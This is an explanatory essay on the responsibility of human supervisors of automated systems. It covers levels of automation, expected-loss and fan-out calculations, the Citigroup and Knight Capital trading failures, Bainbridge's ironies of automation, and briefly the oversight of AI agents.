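# The responsibility of human supervisors as automated systems grow larger, faster and more interconnected

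## What does the human supervisor of an automated system do, and in what senses is that person responsible?

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person, the supervisor, directs the computer and checks it from time to time. Power-station and chemical-plant operators work this way, as do airline pilots for most of a flight and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own). Questions about a supervisor's responsibility concern what they have to do, how much their actions affect the result, and who answers for the loss when something goes wrong.

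In the control room of a nuclear power station in the early 1980s, a supervisor might spend hours reading displays and occasionally changing a set point, the value that a controller maintains, while automatic controllers held temperatures, pressures and flows steady. If the reactor began to lose coolant, the protective system automatically pushed boron rods into the core and injected water at high pressure, and the supervisor took the follow-up actions. In a milder failure, the protective system stayed idle and the supervisor had to manage the whole event. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) described this division of work. The supervisor relied largely on alarms to understand an accident, and in a large new plant a loss of coolant could set off about 500 alarms in the first minute and 800 in the second minute.

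### The supervisor's tasks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague William Ferrell proposed the term "supervisory control" in 1967 while considering how people on Earth could operate machines on the moon. A radio signal takes about three seconds to travel there and back, so a person steering a mechanical arm on the moon has to stop and wait after every small movement. Sheridan and Ferrell suggested sending the arm a segment of the task and letting a computer beside it work out the movements from its own sensors. The person would then deal with the computer much as a manager deals with staff, who turn general directions into detailed work and send back summaries.

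In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense of supervisory control, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it. The computer itself closes a control loop by sensing the process, acting on it, sensing the result and acting again. It can respond to new information with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. A broader sense also covers a computer that condenses data into a display, or expands a command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The supervisor may not know which kind of control the computer is performing, because the supervisor sees the process and acts on it only through the computer.

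The supervisor's work is a cycle of five tasks. Planning means deciding what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down. Instructing means programming the plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation, which usually runs normally, and adjusting set points while it continues. Intervening means interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, take emergency action by hand or make a repair. Learning means using experience to improve the next plan. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds a sixth task, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The simplest example of a supervisor is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door.

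These tasks follow one another at very different intervals. A supervisor alternates between monitoring and small adjustments almost immediately, switches between intervening and instructing less often, and applies lessons to the next plan only after a long delay. A supervisor therefore has the most freedom when planning, well before anything goes wrong. Intervention is the task that draws attention after an accident, but by the time a supervisor intervenes, earlier decisions have already removed many of the options.

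No supervisor can follow everything that happens in a complex system, and Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that a person could always absorb all the relevant facts even with access to them. The supervisor therefore has to trust the machine to supply the right information and give a warning when something needs attention. A supervisor who distrusts a sound system spends time checking its lower levels and, past some point, would rather do the work by hand. People can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cited a 1982 study by Wood in which relative novices, offered an algorithm for a task, sometimes chose the computer despite readily available evidence that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

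### Levels of automation

How much the supervisor does depends on how far the machine goes before the person has a say. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced a scale for this. The version below follows *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers. The right-hand column adds what each level leaves to the person.

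| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Ranks the alternatives | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one way | Chooses whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Can only veto |
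| 7 | Selects a method, carries it out and always reports it | Receives the report |
| 8 | Selects a method, carries it out and reports it on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Selects a method and carries it out without reference to the person | Nothing |

Between levels 5 and 6, the supervisor's role changes from approving actions to vetoing them. At level 5 the system acts only if someone approves, so a supervisor who is busy elsewhere merely delays the work. At level 6 the system acts unless someone objects, so the same busy supervisor lets the action through. From level 7 upward the supervisor has no veto. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay that dates from the late 1980s, used a shorter scale with the same boundary, in which the machine acts either when the human approves or at a particular time unless the human disapproves.

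Approval at level 5 can give a person little real choice, since they can only accept or reject one proposal. They have even less if the machine also supplies all the evidence for it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, asked whether a person who has no independent source of information, and who does what the system indicates, should answer for the resulting harm. Following the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, they also noted that a single system can sit at several levels at once, because a designer can automate gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting to different degrees. A weapon may find and classify targets by itself but leave the decision to fire to a person. The phrase "a human in the loop" therefore gives little information about what the human contributes.

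### Four senses of responsibility

Douer and Meyer distinguish four senses of responsibility, drawing on philosophy and law. Role responsibility consists of the duties a person or party has in advance. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions changed the outcome, or could have changed it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss or bear a penalty. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. When a worker uses a hand tool, the same person usually bears all four.

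The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 shows how they can diverge. As Sheridan recounted from the accident report, the pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". Because the airplane was below the altitude selected in the system, the autopilot began a climb instead. The pilot disconnected it and moved the thrust levers to idle. That movement put the autothrottle, which can control engine power automatically, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot then pitched the airplane down. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the observer all missed the change of mode. Altitude and then airspeed fell. The crew tried to abandon the landing at about 100 feet but failed, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall.

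Watching the airspeed was part of the crew's job, so they had role responsibility. Causal responsibility extends beyond the crew, because the outcome was changed both by the pilot's movement of the levers and by a much earlier design decision to make that movement switch the autothrottle to HOLD. The investigators named expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation as factors. Sheridan accepted that more training in the autothrottle's modes was one answer, but added that the design raised serious issues, because a busy crew may be unable to keep track of so many modes and contingencies.

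Legal liability can extend beyond the people operating the system. A court can make an airline pay for its pilots' mistakes or a manufacturer pay for a defective design. Moral responsibility depends on what each person knew and could reasonably have noticed, so a pilot misled by a confusing display deserves less blame than one who ignored a clear warning. An inquiry can establish what caused a crash without deciding who is legally liable or morally responsible.

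The accident also fits poorly with a rule of thumb that Sheridan gave in the same article. He called nearly all aviation automation "adaptable", meaning that the pilot or controller sets its mode and is responsible for that setting. But on Flight 214 the pilot moved a lever, and the system switched to HOLD without the pilot selecting it. It is reasonable to hold a person responsible for a setting only if they can tell what the setting is.

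Douer and Meyer gave three reasons why a supervisor's duties can exceed the supervisor's influence. First, the organization may assign a duty without granting the authority to carry it out, which researchers call a responsibility-authority double bind. Second, the machine may be so opaque that a supervisor with authority cannot use that authority well. Third, because of chance, a supervisor with full power to override every decision may still barely change the odds of a bad outcome when most of the variation comes from the automation or its surroundings. They noted that the law may still treat the supervisor as fully responsible in each case.

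### Designer, manager and operator

Three parties share the decisions that lead up to such a moment. Designers, including outside vendors, specify, build and supply the system. Long before it enters regular use, they decide which functions to automate and to what level, what the displays show, which modes exist and how a person can stop the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that displays, controls and operating procedures reflect how much trust the designer places in the machine and in the operator. Designers therefore influence how the system is operated even though they are not present.

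Managers decide whether to use the system and for what purpose. They also decide how many supervisors it has, how much work those supervisors do and what authority they have to stop it. Managers make these decisions when they introduce the system and revisit them whenever they change a roster, a procedure or a production target. An airline's managers, for example, set the crew's training and the standard procedures it follows on the approach.

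The supervisor is the operator, who acts after the designer and the manager and often has the least time of the three. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that the classic approach to automation leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which the designer could not fully automate. An operator can refuse an instruction or stop the process, but only with the controls the designer provided and the authority the manager granted.

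In practice, a supervisor's role can overlap with a manager's. A person who sets up several AI agents, chooses their permissions and then watches them work makes choices that a manager would make in a chemical plant. It can also be hard to tell after an accident whose decision mattered. Sheridan wrote that when hardware fails, people can usually detect the fault and blame the automation or whoever designed, installed or maintained it. More often, responsibility is unclear because the weather or traffic is unusual, the software does not quite fit the situation, or the people involved slightly misunderstand what the automation is doing. *Social Implications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides for a course on supervisory control, lists four barriers to accountability identified by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: the many people involved, software bugs, the use of the computer as a scapegoat,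 and ownership without liability.

### How the concern developed

Sheridan raised the problem in 1980 in "Computer Control and Human Alienation", an article in MIT's *Technology Review*. He later recalled arguing that automation had alienated its users, who often did not understand how it worked or why it did what it did, and did not quite trust it. Yet they sometimes expected it to know more than it did, which could get them into trouble in unusual situations. In the essay from the late 1980s, he listed several meanings of alienation, including losing physical contact with the product, losing skills and feeling inferior to the machine. The last was that the operator "may abandon responsibility" for what the machine does. The remedy he proposed in that essay was to educate operators and give them a say in decisions about introducing and using the machines.

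In an MIT working paper, Zuboff (1981) described an airline pilot, chosen for his intelligence and stamina, who now watched computer controls make the flight decisions and was bored and angry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had drawn public attention to control rooms. The introduction to the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the accident as "precipitated by operators misinterpreting their instruments". That wording puts the operators first among the causes, though other people had designed the instruments.

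In February 1983 the council convened nine experts for two days in Sarasota, Florida, with Sheridan as chair. Their report, published in 1984, called engineers "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer that controls a process. It also warned that government and industry were adopting the technology whether or not the science of design was ready. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that a supervisor becomes more likely to lose control through an inappropriate action as the span of control widens, more levels separate the supervisor from the process, delays lengthen and effects become more wide-ranging.

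Thirty years later the division of responsibility was still unsettled. In 2014 Sheridan asked how far pilots and controllers are responsible "if events go awry" as automation spreads and complexity rises. He wrote that switching the automation off was no easy solution, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much more than the designers expect. He called on system developers to adopt a policy with "clear guidelines allocating authority and responsibility", but his article did not supply them. His practical advice was mainly for operators, whom he told to learn the logic of the automation and to complain if it was incomprehensible or the training inadequate.

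The 1984 conjecture concerns the chance of losing control. A broader claim, which includes the size of the loss, is that as automated systems grow larger, faster and more interconnected, the amount that depends on the supervisor grows faster than the supervisor's control over it. Someone who moves from supervising one machine to ten identical ones is responsible for ten times as much equipment and, if attention divides evenly, can give each machine a tenth as much attention. In a faster system, more can happen before the supervisor can respond, and a fault can spread through connected machines beyond the one the supervisor is watching.

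The claim could be false, because automation also gives a supervisor means of control that no manual worker had, such as protective systems that act immediately and commands that reach many machines at once. Sheridan and Hennessy described control fanning out from one supervisor to many low-level controllers as a proven principle of organization. They also made an exception to their conjecture for cases in which subordinates exercise local control by interpreting the supervisor's general commands. Where low-level controllers can do that reliably, one person might answer for far more equipment without being more likely to lose control of it.

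## Why does more money depend on each supervisor as systems grow?

Companies automate partly so that fewer people can run more equipment. This leads to aggregation, where each supervisor is responsible for more machines, money and decisions. A crew may shrink while its ship stays the same size, or one person may take over several machines that each used to have an operator. If a supervisor can send one instruction to every machine at once, a single mistake affects all of them.

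Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* reports that automation made it possible to operate a cargo ship or oil tanker with as few as 8 to 12 people, compared with 30 to 40 some forty years earlier. If a ship and its cargo are worth $100 million, that is about $2.9 million per person with a crew of 35 and $10 million per person with a crew of 10.

A smaller crew also has fewer people to catch a mistake. Lee and Seppelt argued that automation increases how much each human action affects while reducing redundancy, so errors may be more likely to go undetected and do more damage. Mariners who plotted positions on paper charts checked each other's work and shared doubts. Electronic charts can eliminate those informal checks. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the satellite positioning signal failed and the system began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading.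 The crew followed the electronic chart for more than 24 hours and discovered the failure only when the ship ran aground.

Managers may cut a crew too far if they judge the workload by the easiest part of the job. Lee and Seppelt noted that automation for open-ocean sailing reduces the work at sea, which prompts companies to employ fewer people. Those people then have to handle the port, where the automation helps less and the work is harder. A crew large enough for most of a voyage may therefore be too small for the port, where mistakes are most likely.

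### Expected loss per supervisor

The loss that a supervisor can expect to answer for in a year depends on four quantities:

L = N × f × p × c

Here N is the number of units under one supervisor, f is the number of faults per unit per year, p is the chance that the supervisor misses a fault, and c is the loss from each missed fault. The formula assumes that a fault costs nothing if the supervisor catches it in time.

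Suppose a supervisor oversees 5 units, each with two faults a year. The supervisor misses 5 percent of the faults, and each missed fault costs the company $100,000. The expected loss is 5 × 2 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $50,000 a year. Now suppose the company gives the same person 50 units, and the share of missed faults rises to 20 percent because each unit gets less attention. The expected loss becomes 50 × 2 × 0.20 × $100,000, or $2 million a year. The loss is forty times as large because there are ten times as many units and each fault is four times as likely to be missed.

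The company may still save money by using one supervisor for all 50 units. Ten supervisors with 5 units each would run the same units at a total expected loss of $500,000. Replacing them with one supervisor adds $1.5 million in expected losses but saves nine salaries, so the company gains if each supervisor costs more than about $167,000 a year. Even then, the remaining supervisor is responsible for forty times as much expected loss as each supervisor was before.

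Expected loss grows faster than the number of units only if one of the other quantities also rises. If better alarms kept the share of missed faults at 5 percent, 50 units would produce an expected loss of $500,000, exactly ten times the original figure. The supervisor's expected loss would stay at $50,000 only if the supervisor missed just one fault in 200 or, with 20 percent still going unnoticed, each unit had just one fault every twenty years.

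Experiments suggest that supervision gets worse as the number of units rises, although they do not give a general value for p. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, described simulations in which operators supervised several Tomahawk missiles in flight. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came quickly or slowly. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The people in these studies gave only high-level instructions, so the limit remained even without manual work. Cummings and colleagues cautioned that the results were narrow in scope. Performance scores also do not show how many faults a supervisor would miss.

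In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to noticing a fault. Participants watched seven-second videos of simulated drones flying across a map and had to report the color of the one drone that vanished partway through. In one study, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. In another, 18 people watched groups of 8 to 24 drones, with larger changes in size.

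Adding or removing two or four drones had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell below the level for groups of constant size when the group grew by eight from one video to the next, and improved when it shrank by eight. People also reported that their workload stayed high after a small decrease. If the result carries over to real work, a supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's machines may miss more than someone who has had the same number all day. Hunt and colleagues pointed out that a computer could flag many real drone failures automatically, and that supervisors would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

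### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derived it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to get the robot working properly again.

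Each robot goes through a cycle of length NT + IE and needs the person for IE of it. The fraction of the person's time that one robot takes is therefore IE / (NT + IE). A person has only one whole unit of time to divide, so the number of robots is the inverse of that fraction:

Fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT / IE + 1

The ratio NT / IE is the number of other robots the person can attend to while one robot works alone, and the 1 stands for that robot.

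If warehouse robots work alone for 10 minutes and then need 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1, or 6. The supervisor spends 2 minutes on each of the six robots and returns to the first after 12 minutes, just as it needs help again. With ten robots, a full round takes 20 minutes. Each robot spends 12 of those minutes working or receiving attention and the other 8, or 40 percent of its time, waiting.

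Robots can start having to wait well before the supervisor has ten of them. A supervisor returning to a robot after several minutes must first work out what it has been doing. If that takes an extra minute, each visit lasts 3 minutes and fan-out drops to about 4.3, so the supervisor can keep up with only four robots. With six, each would wait 5 minutes in every round. Robots also rarely need help at regular intervals. When two need it at the same time, one has to wait even if the supervisor has enough time on average.

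Olsen and Goodrich recognized that the simple formula overstates what people can do. Interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember each robot's state, abilities and control mode. Some tasks don't benefit from more robots, and too many robots in a small space get in each other's way. A designer can raise fan-out by making robots slower, since a slower robot goes longer before it needs help, but each robot may then get less done.

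Researchers can measure fan-out by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. They can also give a person more robots than anyone could use and count how many are working effectively at any time. Interaction effort is harder to measure because much of it is thinking, which an observer cannot time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured fan-out and the time a robot remains active, and calculated interaction effort from them.

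Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working, is a poor guide to how many machines a person can supervise safely, because a person at that limit has no spare time. That may be acceptable if a robot in trouble stops and waits for help, but it is much riskier if a robot can go wrong while appearing to work normally. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot that moves quickly toward its target while heading into a dead end. In their experiments, people frequently noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong. A supervisor who goes from one request for help to the next has little chance to do that, so assigning machines up to the full fan-out may increase the share of faults that go unnoticed.

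### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested much larger groups in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the person who commanded one team's swarm in field exercises at US Army urban training sites. The swarm had about 100 ground and aerial robots of different kinds.

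The commander selected a "play" for the robots to carry out and made small adjustments, much as a quarterback does in American football, rather than steering each robot. Adams told Oregon State University that a single human could not drive that many vehicles. One choice covered many robots, which greatly reduced the interaction effort for each in the fan-out formula.

During the exercises, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. In the final exercise, the researchers also collected physiological sensor data. An algorithm estimated overall workload from five components. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. Adams said that the periods of overload lasted only a few minutes at a time and that the heat, cold or wind was often challenging, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's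 *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

IEEE Spectrum reported that human controllers were overloaded 3 percent of the time in one particularly challenging experiment that lasted several days. It cited a paper in a different journal, so the figure may not come from exactly the same data as the 2023 study. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) described a separate OFFSET project that planned for even more vehicles. Four years of tests at five urban training ranges led to an exercise designed to find out whether one operator could command more than 150.

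OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct a very large group of robots when the robots handle the details. It is weaker evidence about missed faults, because a swarm can complete its mission even if some of its robots fail, while a company that flies packages over a city has to care about every drone. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reported Adams's argument that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but that one person would have to be responsible for many of them. For that company, even 3 percent of an eight-hour shift is about 14 minutes of overload, likely when many things are happening at once, and one of them may be a fault.

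### When every unit has the same fault

The earlier example of 50 units assumed that each unit fails separately, but units that run the same software can fail together. That makes the worst day far more expensive, even if the total number of failures, and therefore the expected loss, stays the same.

The table below compares two versions of the example. In both, the supervisor oversees 50 units and misses 20 percent of faults, and each missed fault costs $100,000 per affected unit. In the version with separate faults, 100 faults a year affect one unit each. In the version with shared faults, two faults a year each affect all 50 units, and the supervisor either catches each fault for all the units or misses it for all of them.

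| | Separate faults | Shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a year | 100 | 2 |
| Loss from each missed fault | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Expected loss in a year | $2 million | $2 million |
| How years differ | Between $1.2 million and $2.8 million in about 97 percent of years | Nothing in 64 percent of years, $5 million in 32 percent, $10 million in 4 percent |
| A very bad day | $300,000, about once a century | $5 million, about once every two and a half years |

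With separate faults, the company sees a loss of about $2 million every year and can decide whether another supervisor would be worth the cost. With shared faults, it loses nothing in most years, but a single missed fault costs $5 million. There is about a one-in-four chance of three years in a row without a loss. The supervisor's record would then look perfect, and a manager could easily conclude that one supervisor is enough.

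The comparison assumes that shared and separate faults are equally easy to miss. A shared fault might be easier to notice because 50 units malfunction together. It could also be harder to understand if it sets off hundreds of alarms, as a loss of coolant could in 1980s nuclear plants.

Software makes shared faults an ordinary concern. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cited operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defense is to use different designs so that one error does not disable them all. This can make supervision harder, because the supervisor has to understand how each design behaves. Identical machines are easier to supervise in large numbers, which gives managers a reason to prefer them even though a single fault could disable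 them all at once.

### The Citigroup trading error

A supervisor can also cause a shared fault by giving one wrong instruction that a computer turns into many actions. This happened at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London-based trading firm, on May 2, 2022. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each described the events in a *Final Notice* (2024).

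The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. A tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The system had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 orders in 13 countries totalling $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

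The trader checked the size of the order, but only in one field. That field relied on an outside price feed that was not working, so the system substituted a price of minus 1. It multiplied 58 million by minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the amount the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a.m., the system displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard blocks with soft blocks, and a trader could override only the soft ones. One soft block applied to any order worth more than $100 million in total. Because of the missing price data, its warning showed only that the system could not find the total value, and according to the PRA the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. The trader could have cancelled everything but chose to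 override the soft warnings.

Hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the orders. A final confirmation window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Another $7 billion of orders failed to enter the trading algorithm, which started to sell the other $189 billion in small pieces over the day. Automatic controls suspended a further $163 billion while the algorithm was selling.

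The firm had staff assigned to watch for such problems, but they did not catch this one. The team that normally monitored these trades was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received alerts for 284 unusually large orders and did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A third team saw only a fraction of the alerts because its software had filtered out the rest. It sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had stopped it.

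The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 a.m. while checking another system for a different reason. That system showed that the firm had a large and growing bet against European shares, when the trader expected a bet in their favor. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10 a.m. after several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and it lost $48 million. A major index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sale. The mistaken order was for $444 billion, which Fortune (2024) described as the size of the sale, but the firm's controls and the trader stopped nearly all of it.

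The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after discounts for settling. The regulators accepted that the trader's input error was the immediate cause, but found that the firm's controls should have prevented the orders from reaching the market. The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of an order. The firm's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but no one had added it for the London desk.

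The firm added the limit within two weeks of the error and set it at $4 billion. That limit would have cancelled the entire $444 billion order, but it would still allow an order almost 70 times as large as the trader intended. The level of a limit therefore matters as much as whether it exists. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the firm had also loosened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved by a set percentage. It had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that the control would have suspended more of the orders at the old setting.

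The firm had also had trouble with alerts in May 2018. Staff monitoring another large trade saw an alert about its purchase side but did not see the matching alert about its sale side until after the market had closed. They completed part of the purchase without the sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The PRA noted that the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in order. When one person or team is responsible for thousands of orders, the chance of missing an important order depends heavily on which alerts the system displays first.

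### AI agents

AI agents let one person start many tasks at once, with much less equipment than a factory or a fleet of drones requires. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argued that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. The supervisor then has to decide which agents need attention. Foster proposed rules for when an agent should stop and ask a person, but noted that frequent questions delay the work and use up the supervisor's attention, while infrequent ones allow more irreversible mistakes.

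One person may not be able to supervise more agents just because each one works alone for longer. Suppose an agent writes code for 30 minutes and a person takes 10 minutes to review it. By the fan-out formula, the person can supervise 30 / 10 + 1, or 4, agents. If a newer agent works for an hour and produces twice as much code, the review may take 20 minutes, and the fan-out is still 4. The supervisor could skim the code and take on more agents, but would probably miss more faults.

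A company could have a second AI model do some of the reviewing. Grosvenor and colleagues warned that a reviewing model often shares the training and blind spots of the model it checks. Agents that run on the same model can also repeat the same mistake across many tasks. Adding agents or AI reviewers of the same kind may therefore give less protection than a supervisor might expect from their number.

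Foster did not say how many agents one person can supervise, and that number can't be worked out from a company's total number of agents. A company running 30,000 agents at once might have 3,000 supervisors with 10 agents each or 30 supervisors with 1,000 each. Each supervisor's share of the risk would be at least a hundred times as large in the second case. To estimate the expected loss, one would also need to know what the agents are allowed to do, because an agent that drafts memos cannot cause nearly as much loss as one that can make payments or delete a customer database.

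## Can a person step in before a fast system has done its damage?

The expected-loss formula leaves out the damage that a fault does before the supervisor catches and stops it. If the damage builds up at a steady rate, the loss is:

Loss = r × T

Here r is the rate of loss and T is the intervention time, which has four parts:

T = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop

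Suppose a faulty program at an online shop sets prices too low and costs the company $5,000 a minute. The supervisor takes 10 minutes to notice, 15 minutes to find the cause, 4 minutes to decide to shut the program down and 1 minute to do it. Those 30 minutes cost the company $150,000. If the shop made ten times as many sales, the same 30 minutes would cost $1.5 million. To keep the loss at $150,000, the supervisor would have to complete all four steps in 3 minutes.

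A company can also start with the largest loss it is willing to accept and divide it by the rate of loss. The result is the supervisor's time budget. Training, displays and stop controls each help with different parts of it:

| Part of the intervention time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Alarms that sound, and displays that show each limit beside the current value |
| Understanding | Practice on a simulator, and displays that trace a problem to its source |
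| Deciding | A rule for when to stop, and authority to stop without asking a manager |
| Stopping | One tested control that cuts off the whole system |

Sometimes changing the order of the steps saves the most. If the shop's supervisor can safely shut the program down before looking for the cause, the 15 minutes of diagnosis no longer add to the loss, which falls to $75,000. Bainbridge went further and recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. That doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, because someone or something has to keep flying it.

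### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a US brokerage firm that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software release caused it to lose more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

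Knight's order router took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

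In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

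When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

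Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the loss also depended on the prices at which it got rid of its unwanted positions. At that rate, a firm willing to lose $1 million would have about six seconds to step in.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it cost any money. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30 a.m. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived.

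Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large volume of positions building up in one account, but they took much longer to understand the problem. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main risk screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, too quickly for anyone watching the screen to act.

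Knight also lacked procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, which increased the rate of loss.

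If staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $50 million, assuming losses built up at the average rate. An earlier check might have prevented the loss entirely. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the software release could have revealed the missed server. It also found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

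At Citigroup in 2022, the trader took 11 minutes to discover the mistake after the warnings appeared, then about three minutes to cancel the orders. Better alerts could have saved most of that time. Knight's senior staff, by contrast, already knew something was wrong, so they needed a quick way to find the source or permission to stop without finding it.

### Why people notice late

Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation itself makes it harder for people to step in. The operator has to do the tasks the designer could not automate, watch the automatic system, and either take over or call for help when it fails.

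Taking over requires skills that the operator may no longer practice. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process from one level to another smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last action.

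Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people more easily recall what they use often. Even an operator who remembers how the plant works needs to know what it is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and may have to act on very little information.

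People are bad at watching for rare events, so continuous watching is unlikely to solve this problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Asking operators to write down readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

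A company often installs a computer because it can weigh more factors and decide faster than a person. Even an attentive operator therefore cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control.

An operator who has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but may have the opposite. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

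Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Well-practiced responses could give them more time in some emergencies. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to learn general strategies for solving problems. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response essential. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued against building the system.

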